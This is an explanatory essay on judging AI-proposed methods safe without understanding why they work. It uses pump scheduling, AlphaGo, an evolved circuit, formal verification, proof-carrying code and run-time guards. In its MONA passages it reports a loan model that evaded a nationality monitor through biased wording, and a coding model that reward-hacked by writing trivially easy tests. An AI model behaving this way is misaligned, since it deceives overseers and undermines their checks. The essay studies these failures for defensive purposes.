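# Judging an AI's method safe without knowing why it works

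## Two questions about an unfamiliar method

Artificial intelligence systems now design things such as machine schedules, software and work plans, and people must then decide whether to use them. Sometimes a design works and nobody can say why. The people responsible may still be able to establish that it will do no harm, because what makes a design effective is often different from what keeps it within bounds. One problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is whether knowing that a design is safe can substitute for knowing why it works. The answer affects which designs people use and how they train the systems that produce them.

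Suppose a town stores its drinking water in a tank on a hill. The waterworks fills the tank with electric pumps, and the price of electricity changes every hour. An AI system proposes a pump schedule and revises it each hour using the tank gauge, the record of past demand and the electricity tariff. In a month's trial the electricity bill falls by 8 percent, but no engineer can explain why. The pumps sometimes run when electricity is expensive and stand idle when it is cheap. The engineers want to know why the schedule saves money and whether the water in the tank will stay between 1 and 5 metres deep. Below 1 metre the town may run dry, and above 5 metres the tank overflows.

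This example is realistic, except perhaps for the missing explanation. In *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, Kley-Holsteg (2026) used five years of records from a German water supplier and found that scheduling pumps by forecasts of demand and prices cut costs by up to 9 percent compared with a schedule that ignored prices, but somewhat increased operational risk. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a controller that minimises the pumps' electricity cost while keeping tank levels within fixed limits. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems modelled on real industrial tasks, a program that learned by trial and error ran the pumps of a simulated town network and kept it more resilient than several fixed rules did.

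The engineers can answer one of their questions without the other. Suppose the tank has straight walls and a floor of 400 square metres, so each metre of depth holds 400 cubic metres of water. The pumps deliver 300 cubic metres an hour when they run, and the town draws between 60 and 240 cubic metres an hour. The change in level over an hour is the water pumped in, minus the water drawn out, divided by 400. With the pumps off, the level falls by at most 240/400 = 0.6 metres. With the pumps on, it rises by at most (300 − 60)/400 = 0.6 metres. So when the level is between 1.6 and 4.4 metres, either instruction is safe for the next hour. Below 1.6 metres, the engineers can insist that the pumps run, which raises the level by at least 0.15 metres an hour even at peak demand. Above 4.4 metres, they can insist that the pumps stop, which lowers the level by at least 0.15 metres an hour.

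That calculation doesn't use the price of electricity, so an engineer can be confident about the water level without knowing what the pumping will cost. Her confidence does depend on the calculation's premises. A burst main would invalidate the maximum of 240, and a failed pump would invalidate the guaranteed 300. Kley-Holsteg uses the same kind of calculation for the real tank, and guards against pump failure by setting the lower thresholds as if no water would flow in for up to an hour.

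### Four combinations

A *method* is a plan, policy, program or design that an AI system proposes or has learned for reaching a goal. The *overseer* decides whether a method may be used or rewarded, and could be one engineer, a committee or a trusted checking program. *Endorsement* is the overseer's decision, on stated grounds, to allow a method.

*Success understanding* means knowing why a method achieves its goal, well enough to say when it would fail to. An engineer would have it if she found, say, that the schedule saves power by pumping when the tank is low and the water has less far to rise, and that the saving would vanish in a heatwave, when the town needs the tank full. *Safety understanding* means knowing why a method stays within its constraints and has bounded side effects. A *constraint* is a stated limit that the method must never break, here the 1 and 5 metres. A *side effect*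 is any change the method causes that isn't part of its goal, whether or not anyone set a limit on it. The arithmetic above shows that the schedule meets the constraint, but it doesn't cover side effects. The schedule might let water stand for days until it goes stale, or wear out the pumps by starting them forty times a day. So explaining why the tank level stays within its limits is only part of safety understanding, and probably the easiest part.

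An overseer may have both kinds of understanding, either one alone, or neither.

Engineers normally aim to have both. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers and astronomers expected to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules well. Such reasoning tends to cover hazards as well as purposes, since someone who knows what a hinge is for has a fair idea of what happens if it sticks.

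Success understanding without safety understanding is just as familiar. Suppose a waterworks manager proposes switching the pumps off for six hours every evening, when power costs three times as much. Everybody sees why the bill would fall, but that doesn't show that the tank will hold enough water. The level can drop by 0.6 metres an hour, or 3.6 metres over the evening, so a tank that starts at 4 metres could end the evening at 0.4 metres, well under the 1-metre mark.

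An overseer can also lack both while believing that all is well. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to handle simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than anyone could without using nationality, yet the monitor rarely penalised it. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably or more doubtfully depending on where the applicant came from. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it wrote a kinder summary for the Welsh woman and a suspicious one for the English woman. Someone who watched only the score and the monitor would have been wrong about both why the model did well and whether it followed its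 rule.

The remaining case is safety understanding without success understanding, and I'll call a method in this position *contained but unexplained*. The AI's pump schedule is an example, at least if the engineers can also bound its side effects. Google's data centres provide a similar real case. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how possible actions would change energy use, and picks the action that uses the least energy while meeting the operators' safety constraints. A local control system then checks the action against its own list of limits before carrying it out. The company reported average energy savings of around 30 percent, and some of the system's methods surprised the operators. One of these turned out to be simple, as the system was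 using winter weather to make colder water than usual. The local check did not depend on anyone knowing this. The developers accepted smaller savings in exchange for safety by deliberately holding the system to a narrow operating range.

### Methods that people would not have found

An overseer who allowed only methods that someone can explain would avoid the difficulty, but this policy conflicts with two of the most productive techniques in AI, which select methods by their results alone.

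One is search, which generates many candidates, scores each of them, and keeps the best. A search over pump schedules might try a million patterns of on and off hours and return the cheapest as a list of hours, with no reasons attached. The other is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts and receives a number, the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Ordinarily the procedure also counts later rewards, so an action with a low immediate reward can become more likely if it leads to high rewards many steps later. After enough rounds, the result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In modern systems the policy consists of the numerical settings of a neural network, which nobody can simply read as an argument.

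AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go, combined the two. It learned first from games between human players, as Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond*, and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. When choosing a move, it searched only the more promising lines of play. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open part of the board, and professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, which won the game.

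People came to understand the move fairly quickly. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that an earlier AlphaGo stone, played against professional habit at move 15, proved useful in combination with moves 29 and 37, and that the area became ten points of territory. Over the next year, players studied AlphaGo's other novelties and began to copy them. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains one of these, an early corner invasion that textbooks had long discouraged because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out the last exchanges of the textbook sequence, so it gained the territory and gave away much less influence. A player who knows this can judge when the invasion is worth trying, and so has success understanding in the full sense.

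Agreement from another machine is less useful than this. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a later Go program, which would have made one other exchange and then played the same move as AlphaGo. This is decent evidence that the move was strong, but it doesn't explain why.

The explanation for Move 37 came after it was played, so an overseer who demanded one beforehand would have forbidden the move. Farquhar and colleagues say that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous it was.

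The example of Go may not generalise, though. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the quality of Move 37 to Go's perfectly specified reward. Training rewarded winning, which was all the designers wanted, and the rules leave no doubt about who has won. The move also couldn't do any damage, since the program could only place stones on legal points and the worst possible result was a lost game. People could therefore tell from the rules that the move was safe, and use the final score to judge whether it had worked.

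The waterworks has nothing of the kind. The engineers want clean water for the whole town at a reasonable price for decades, and a low bill is only a stand-in for that. A new schedule might lower the bill through a real saving, or only because the electricity meter under-records whenever two pumps start together. Farquhar and colleagues see the same problem wherever a reward may be wrong. They say an incomprehensible strategy may be a good one that people had never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because it leads to situations the reward's designers never considered. They doubt that people can always tell which it is, or even notice that they need to.

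### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

The bad possibility is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. The loan model is one example. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write the program, rewarding it when the program passed those tests. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. Training produced tests that were correct but far too easy. The measured score rose, but the programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests.

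Anyone who had asked why that model scored so well, and got a true answer, would have caught the trick immediately. This is the best reason for wanting success understanding even when a method seems safe. How strong the reason is depends largely on whether the argument for safety would still hold if the success turned out to be bogus. A pump schedule that merely fooled the electricity meter would still keep the tank between 1 and 5 metres, so the town would have its water even though the savings weren't real. The loan model's trick broke the one rule the model was supposed to keep, so the argument for its safety would fail too.

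The overseer also has some influence over which methods turn up, since endorsement includes deciding what to reward in training. *Outcome-based supervision* rewards results, such as a lower bill at the end of the month. *Process-based supervision* rewards steps, so an engineer rates each proposed pumping decision on how sensible it looks, before anyone has seen a bill. Ought treats the two as ends of a spectrum and expects most systems to fall between them. It worries that a sufficiently capable system rewarded for outcomes will find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. It also concedes that training directly on a measured result can almost always beat process-based supervision on that measure.

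Rewarding results is how one gets both Move 37 and the easy tests. Rewarding steps should make both rarer, because an engineer will seldom give high marks to a step that makes no sense to her. *MONA* proposes a training method in which an overseer rewards each step by its expected usefulness. The paper accepts the loss of moves like Move 37, which it considers difficult or impossible to reach this way. But a step can "make sense" to the engineer in two ways. She might see how it will save money, or see only that it can do no harm. An overseer who requires only the second will approve many more methods.

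May an overseer endorse a contained but unexplained method, and on what conditions? An overseer who always refuses will reject real discoveries along with the hacks. One who agrees is relying solely on an argument like the one about the tank, even though the AI may have succeeded for a reason that nobody has thought of and that the argument's premises implicitly rule out.

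## What it means to know why a method succeeds

An engineer understands why the pump schedule saves money only if she can say when the savings would stop. She may say she knows why because she has watched the bill fall month after month, heard an explanation from the supplier, or looked over the schedule and judged it sensible, but none of these is enough for her to say when the schedule would fail to save money.

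An overseer has success understanding of a method when she has a correct account of how it reaches its goal and can use that account to work out whether the method would still reach that goal under other conditions, including untried ones. Success understanding therefore always concerns a particular goal and range of conditions. For example, an engineer may have success understanding of a method for ordinary weeks but not for floods.

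The account has to be correct, and a wrong one can be just as fluent. Suppose an engineer believes that the schedule saves money by pumping at night, when power is cheap. If the electricity company starts charging one price at all hours, she will expect the savings to vanish and switch the schedule off. But if the schedule really saves money by pumping when the tank is low, the flat price makes no difference, and she has switched off a good schedule unnecessarily. Philosophers disagree about whether all understanding must rest on truth, but an overseer who wants to foresee failures needs a true account.

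The overseer also has to be able to use the account. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, proposes that understanding why something happens takes both a grasp of a successful explanation and the ability to form rational intentions with it across a range of conceivable conditions. An engineer, for example, might intend to suspend the schedule before a heatwave. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, draws a related contrast between knowing a fact, which is judged by how someone came to believe it, and understanding something, which is judged by what she can achieve. That suggests testing the overseer by asking her what-if questions and checking whether her answers turn out to be right. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, likewise argue that theories of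 understanding have implications for how people should reason, which researchers can compare with how people do reason.

### Track records, borrowed explanations and the practised eye

A track record is a reasonable basis for expecting success, and doctors prescribe some drugs on little else. Suppose the schedule cut the bill on each of 30 trial days. A schedule that failed on one day in ten would have only about a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 days without a failure (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the engineers can be fairly confident that theirs fails on fewer than one day in ten. But this only holds if future days are like the trial days. If the trial took place in a mild spring, the calculation doesn't apply to August. The engineers can't tell from the record which differences matter, and they wouldn't learn more about hot days by testing the schedule on a hundred mild ones.

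Hearing the explanation from somebody else may not help much either. Philosophers often discuss a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. One person learns the cause from a reliable source, while an experienced investigator works it out by inspecting the ruins. Both know why the house burned down, but the investigator can judge far better whether a different fuse box would have saved it. Philosophers disagree about whether her advantage is simply that she knows more facts. Morita notes that Alison Hills and Henk de Regt, among others, deny that understanding why something happened reduces to knowing facts.

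An overseer can leave that dispute open. On either view, a manager who can repeat that "the schedule pumps when the tank is low" but can't say what follows for a heatwave lacks what he needs. The difference between repeating an explanation and understanding it matters more when the proposal comes from an AI system, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it proposes. The explanation may be true, and studying it may lead the manager to understand the schedule, but his ability to recite it doesn't show that he understands.

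Some people can see that an action is good but can't say why. A pump operator with thirty years' experience might look at a schedule and know at once that it will work. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, meant something like this by "understand" in an exchange with the researcher Paul Christiano. The overseer has to see for herself that the action is good, but doesn't have to be able to give a reason. The advantage of this kind of judgment over a track record is that it applies to a new proposal before anyone has tried it. But it is least dependable for proposals unlike anything the judge has seen. For example, the professional Go players who watched AlphaGo play Move 37 mistook it for an error.

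If the operator could reliably predict which weeks the schedule will save money, including unfamiliar ones, he would have at least some understanding of why it works, even if he could never put it into words.

### Opacity

Many AI methods rely on computations that nobody can follow step by step, but people may still be able to understand why these methods succeed. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that matter for justifying its result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to check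 every one.

Later writers have refined the idea. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some cases, particularly in simulation and machine learning, don't arise from the person's limits. If he is right, a more capable engineer won't always be able to remove the opacity.

Still, an opaque process may produce a method people can understand. An engineer may be able to predict how a heatwave will affect the savings without following the arithmetic inside the AI system that proposed the schedule.

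Someone can also have every detail of a system and still not understand why it behaves as it does. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it. An overseer with a complete printout of a neural network's settings might be in much the same position. She needs a description at a level where she can pick out the things that make the difference.

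Opacity can also lift with time, as it did for Move 37.

### How much understanding, and what it predicts

Almost all philosophers agree that understanding comes in degrees. For an overseer, the useful measure of how well she understands a method is which of its failures she could foresee.

Suppose the waterworks engineer starts with only the results of the month's trial. She then experiments and finds that the savings shrink whenever she keeps the tank fuller. Next she works out that this happens because the pumps push water in through the bottom of the tank, so they have to lift it higher when the tank is full.

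Finally, she calculates the expected saving. The floor of the tank is 21 metres above the wells. Under the old schedule, the pumps mostly ran when the water was about 4 metres deep, so they lifted it 25 metres. Under the AI's schedule, they mostly run when it is about 2 metres deep, so they lift it 23 metres. The energy needed to raise water is proportional to the height, so if friction is small and the average price of power hasn't changed, the saving should be 2/25, or 8 percent.

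| What the engineer grasps | What she can predict | What could still surprise her |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule saved money in the trial | Similar savings in similar months | Almost any change, since she doesn't know which ones matter |
| Savings shrink when the tank is fuller | Little saving in a heatwave, when the town needs a full tank | A change in something she never varied, such as the pipework |
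| A fuller tank means a higher lift | No saving if the pipe enters over the rim, because the water must climb to the rim anyway | The size of the saving in another town |
| The heights and the formula | A saving of only 2 percent for a tank whose floor is 96 metres up | Anything outside the account, such as a worn pump |

She can also use the numbers to check whether she has explained the whole saving. The bill fell by 8 percent, as her explanation predicts. If it had predicted only 3 percent, she would have good reason to look for another cause, perhaps a meter that under-records. An engineer who knew only that a lower tank saves power would have accepted any fall in the bill as confirmation.

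The pump example is tidy because the mechanism is simple, and also because it's invented.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search modelled on natural selection to design an electronic circuit, which he describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip, which software can rewire, but it could not use a clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and a cycle of either tone lasts about a hundred thousand times longer, so many people thought the task was impossible.

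Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a circuit. A computer loaded every circuit onto the physical chip, scored its output, and bred a new generation from the better ones with a few random changes. He could leave the search unrestricted because no arrangement of the cells could damage the chip. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect.

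Nobody could have worked out why the circuit worked from its design alone, even though all 1,800 bits were available to inspect. Only 32 of the cells mattered. Several of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson did learn something about when the circuit would fail. When he heated and cooled the chip, the circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but it began to falter on the high tone at 43 °C and on the low tone at 23.5 °C. He could explain why. The circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only by the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. This gave him a fair degree of success understanding. He also had reason to expect trouble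 if he moved the circuit, and when he copied it to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 percent. After another 100 generations at the new position, the search had produced a perfect circuit again.

Researchers later analyzed the circuit and could explain only part of how it worked. Whenever the input goes high, the whole circuit stops changing within tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again, it responds correctly to how long the input had been high. The researchers could not find where the circuit kept this information in the meantime. A simulation failed to reproduce the effect, and so did a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon. They did understand how the rest of the circuit turned this small effect into a clear output.

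Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a brief test would miss. The researchers also judged such a change highly unlikely in this circuit, because it returns to the same stable state every time the input goes high. They could predict this without knowing how the circuit measures time. But the part they couldn't explain tied the circuit to its chip. The design performed worse on another chip of the same type, and without knowing what held the memory, nobody could have predicted which chips would suit it.

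### Chess ideas recovered from AlphaZero

Sometimes people can deliberately recover the reasons a method works. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

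When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many continuations and prefers some to others. Its network represents each position as a list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ from an inferior one. They kept v sparse, so that most of its entries were zero, and called it a concept. For a plan that works by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They discarded any concept whose example positions didn't help a second program learn to play similar positions. They also discarded concepts that fitted the patterns in human games as well as those in AlphaZero's.

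Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In total, the four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did no better on 3, and got worse on 2. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because there were only four players, the puzzles before and after may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues also say the lesson may partly have just primed the players to look for strange moves.

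It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. One puzzle shows that a person can know why a single plan succeeds and exactly what would make it fail. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first, tempting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This apparent waste of time lets AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later. The sacrifice works only because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be lost.

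The general concept behind the puzzle is less clear. The researchers warn that their descriptions may not capture its full depth, and concede that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise the concept through practice. But every test puzzle came from a concept they had studied, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would also recognise the positions an overseer would care about most, where the idea looks attractive but loses.

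### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can be certain that a proof works without understanding why. A formal proof is a series of steps that follow fixed rules, and a program such as Lean can check every step mechanically.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Only some of the results have passed a mechanical check. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results have formal versions, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in a proof. A smaller release in August is a clearer example because all ten of its proofs had complete formal versions.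 Quartz (2026) reports that no step remained unproved.

If the goal is to prove a stated theorem, a proof that passes the check has succeeded. The remaining doubts are whether Lean, the proof checker, has a fault and whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. A correct proof stays correct when conditions change, so someone who trusts the check can say that the proof will never fail, even if they haven't followed any of its steps.

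What-if questions show how that differs from success understanding. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether the theorem still holds without one of its assumptions. She can delete the assumption and run the check again. If the proof no longer passes, the theorem may be false without the assumption, or it may be true for a reason that this proof doesn't use. Someone who understands the idea of the proof can often tell which, and can often see whether the same idea would solve a related problem. ETV Bharat reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release said people still need time to understand the results and fit them into existing mathematics.

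Engineers can't check the pump schedule's savings in this way, because the savings depend on future weather, prices and demand, which nobody can write down as premises. They can check the bounds on the water level, which rest on a few premises they can write down.

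## Showing that a method stays within stated limits

The water level in the tank must never fall below 1 metre or rise above 5. Computer scientists have studied requirements that something must never happen since the 1970s, when they needed to prove things about programs too complex to test exhaustively. An overseer can often use their techniques to prove that a method stays within its limits, even though she can't explain why it works.

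### "Never" and "eventually"

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, dealt with programs that run several processes at the same time. The processes can take turns in too many different orders for anyone to try them all. Lamport divided what people need to prove about such programs into two types. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, such as "the tank never overflows." A *liveness property* states that something must happen, such as "every district that loses its water eventually gets it back." Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

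Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the definitions exact. They treat a run of a system as an endless sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as the set of runs that comply with it. If the run ends, its last state simply repeats. Let σᵢ stand for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if

for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that no continuation of σᵢ lies in P.

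In other words, every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. P is a liveness property if

every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

No finite record can ever show that a run has violated a liveness property, because the required event might still happen.

A single reading of 0.9 metres in the tank's log proves that the level broke its limit, even if the tank is full the next day. But a district that has been dry for a week hasn't yet violated the requirement that it "eventually" gets its water back, because the water could still return. Engineers can avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "Every district gets its water back within six hours" is a safety property, since a log showing more than six dry hours proves a violation.

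Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an overseer can split a mixed requirement and work on the parts separately. For example, "the level stays within its limits until the repair crew arrives, and the crew does arrive" combines a prohibition (safety) with an event that has to happen (liveness).

Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. A proof of safety uses an *invariance argument*, which shows that every step preserves some condition. A proof of liveness uses a *well-foundedness argument*, which shows that some quantity keeps moving towards the goal and can't do so forever without reaching it. Programmers had learned this pairing from experience, and Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, derived it from the formal definitions. The difference matters to an overseer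 who can't explain a method, because to prove that something never happens she need only show that no step can bring it about, whereas to prove that something will happen she needs to know that the steps make progress towards it.

However, this distinction doesn't exactly match the one between safety understanding and success understanding. "This month's electricity bill will be under 10,000 euros" has a deadline, so it is formally a safety property, but no engineer can prove it, because the bill depends on the weather and on prices. A safety property also need not involve harm, as in "The pumps never run on Sundays." The limits on the water level are easy to prove mainly because the level can be calculated with simple arithmetic and the engineers control the switch.

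### A proof that covers every schedule

To keep the numbers round, suppose the tank has a floor of 480 square metres, slightly larger than in the opening example. The pumps still deliver 300 cubic metres an hour, and the town still draws between 60 and 240. The level therefore rises by 0.125 to 0.5 metres an hour with the pumps on, and falls by 0.125 to 0.5 metres an hour with them off. In any hour, it changes by at most 0.5 metres.

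The engineers install a guard, a simple device that reads the tank gauge once an hour. If the level is below 1.5 metres, the guard forces the pumps on for the next hour. If the level is above 4.5 metres, it forces them off. Otherwise the pumps follow the AI's schedule. The engineers can now prove that a level that starts between 1 and 5 metres will stay in that range whatever the AI's schedule.

| Level at the hourly check | Pumps for the next hour | Level during that hour |
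|---|---|---|
| From 1 to just under 1.5 metres | Forced on | No lower than at the check, and below 2 metres |
| From 1.5 to 4.5 metres | The schedule decides | Between 1 and 5 metres |
| From just over 4.5 to 5 metres | Forced off | No higher than at the check, and at least 4 metres |

In every row, the level stays between 1 and 5 metres for the whole hour, so it is still in that range at the next check. The same table then applies to every hour after that. A condition that every step preserves is called an *invariant*.

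Lamport's 1977 paper contains a proof with the same pattern. One process puts messages into a buffer that can hold b of them, and another process takes them out. Lamport wanted to show that the number of messages, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, so that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. He attached a condition to each point in the program, then checked that the conditions hold at the start and that no step by either process can break them. The proof doesn't depend on what the messages contain. It even covers runs in which only one process ever executes, although Lamport points out that one has to exclude such runs before proving any liveness property.

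Like the earlier calculation, the tank proof doesn't depend on why the schedule saves money, or even on which schedule is used. Suppose somebody replaces the AI's schedule with one designed to empty the tank by keeping the pumps off whenever the guard allows. If the level starts at 3 metres and the town draws water at the peak rate, the level falls to 2.5, 2, 1.5 and then 1 metre. The guard then forces the pumps on, and the level climbs by 0.125 metres an hour until it reaches 1.5 metres four hours later. The schedule then turns the pumps off and the level falls to 1 metre again, but it can never go lower, although the schedule may well run up a huge bill.

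Proving that a method is safe can therefore be much simpler than explaining why it works. An engineer who wants to explain the savings has to find out how the schedule's decisions interact with the tariff, the pipework and the town's habits. She needs only the fastest rates at which the level can change to prove that it stays within its limits, because the guard overrides the schedule wherever a bad decision could break one.

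The guard's thresholds have to lie inside the limits because it acts only once an hour. A guard that waited for the level to drop below 1 metre might read 1.01 metres at one check and 0.51 at the next. The margin has to be at least as large as the greatest possible change between checks. If the guard read the gauge every two hours, its thresholds would have to be 2 and 4 metres. At every four hours, both thresholds would be 3 metres, and the guard would make nearly every decision in place of the schedule.

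Wide margins can also reduce the saving. By the calculation in the previous section, the AI's schedule saved 8 percent because the pumps mostly ran when the water was about 2 metres deep rather than 4. If the margins raised that depth to 2.5 metres, the pumps would lift the water 23.5 metres, compared with 25 metres at a depth of 4, and the saving would shrink to 6 percent.

### Certificates supplied with the method

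The engineers could ask for evidence that the schedule itself stays within the limits, instead of relying on a guard. A *certificate* is finite evidence, checkable by a simple procedure, that a method satisfies a constraint. Suppose the AI system supplies its schedule as a program, with a proof that the program always orders the pumps on when the level is below 1.5 metres and off when it is above 4.5 metres. A checker can verify the proof, and the table above shows that these orders keep the level within the limits. The engineers don't need to understand the part of the program that decides what to do in between.

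Computer scientists developed this idea to protect operating systems. An operating system's kernel, which controls the whole machine, can save time by running small programs written by outsiders, but a faulty program could corrupt everything else on the computer. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that each program come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. They called this proof-carrying code.

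Necula describes the procedure in full in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The recipient first publishes the policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. For instance, a program may read memory only at certain addresses. The supplier then works out a logical formula from the program, called its *verification condition*. If this formula can be proved, the program obeys the policy. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof. On receiving the package, the recipient works out the formula again from the program itself and checks that the attached proof proves it. If it does, the recipient can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

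The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier. A proof copied from another program will normally fail because it proves the wrong formula. Tampering with the package will either make the check fail or produce another program that obeys the policy. The recipient still has to trust the policy and the checker, but a basic checker takes only a couple of pages of code.

In Necula's main example, a short routine adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read, and that if it finishes, it returns a whole number. But it doesn't show that this number is the sum, or that the routine ever finishes. A routine that returned zero for every list could have an equally valid proof. The recipient would know that the routine is harmless, but would have to check separately whether it works.

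Certificates can give the supplier a lot of freedom. Necula also tested programs that pick out particular packets from network traffic. At the time, people usually made such programs safe by writing them in a restricted language, which the kernel interpreted while checking every use of memory. Necula's versions were hand-written machine code with proofs attached, and they ran ten times faster.

Finding the proofs is the hard part. Someone has to supply an invariant for every loop in the program, which Necula considered very hard in general. He thought the approach probably wouldn't scale to programs of realistic size, and was more hopeful about compilers that would produce a proof along with the code. The supplier can also make the proof easier by changing the program, for example by adding a line that checks that an address is valid before using it. AI systems may make proofs easier to find,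 since a recipient can accept a proof regardless of who or what found it, and some AI systems now write long formal proofs, like the mathematical ones that OpenAI published in 2026.

### Guards around an opaque controller

Even if nobody can prove anything useful about a neural network with millions of settings, engineers can still put a guard around it, as they did with the pump schedule. The best-known general design is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, a baseline controller, which is simpler and usually less efficient, and a decision module that switches between them. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes how engineers can use the advanced controller safely without verifying it, provided they verify the baseline controller and the switching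 logic.

At each check, the decision module measures the state of the system and computes every state the system could reach before the following check if it carried out the advanced controller's next command. If the baseline controller could keep the system within its limits from all of those states, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

The decision module has to hand over while the baseline controller can still keep the system within its limits. Being within them at the moment of handover isn't enough. A car that is 5 metres from a wall and travelling at 100 kilometres an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking system can stop it in time. The tank is an unusually easy case, because the level stops falling as soon as the pumps start.

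The decision module can allow a command that nobody can explain, so long as the system can recover from the result. It doesn't have to judge whether the command is good. Designers of the Boeing 777 used the same principle when they backed up its sophisticated flight control program with one based on the older 747's.

Engineers call this family of safeguards *run-time assurance*. Some versions modify a command instead of replacing it. For example, suppose the level is 1.3 metres and the schedule has the pumps off for an hour. A guard that could act within the hour could leave the pumps off for 36 minutes, during which the level can fall by at most 0.3 metres, and then start them. Engineers may not even need a verified baseline controller. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, start from the Simplex architecture and explore how run-time checks can keep a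 system safe.

Reinforcement learning researchers often call this kind of guard a *shield*. A program that learns by trial and error discovers that an action is bad partly by trying it, so the shield must be in place from the start of training. One kind of shield lets the program choose only from the safe actions, while another lets it choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. At a level of 1.2 metres, a program with the first kind could only choose "on". With the second kind, it might choose "off", but the shield would start the pumps anyway.

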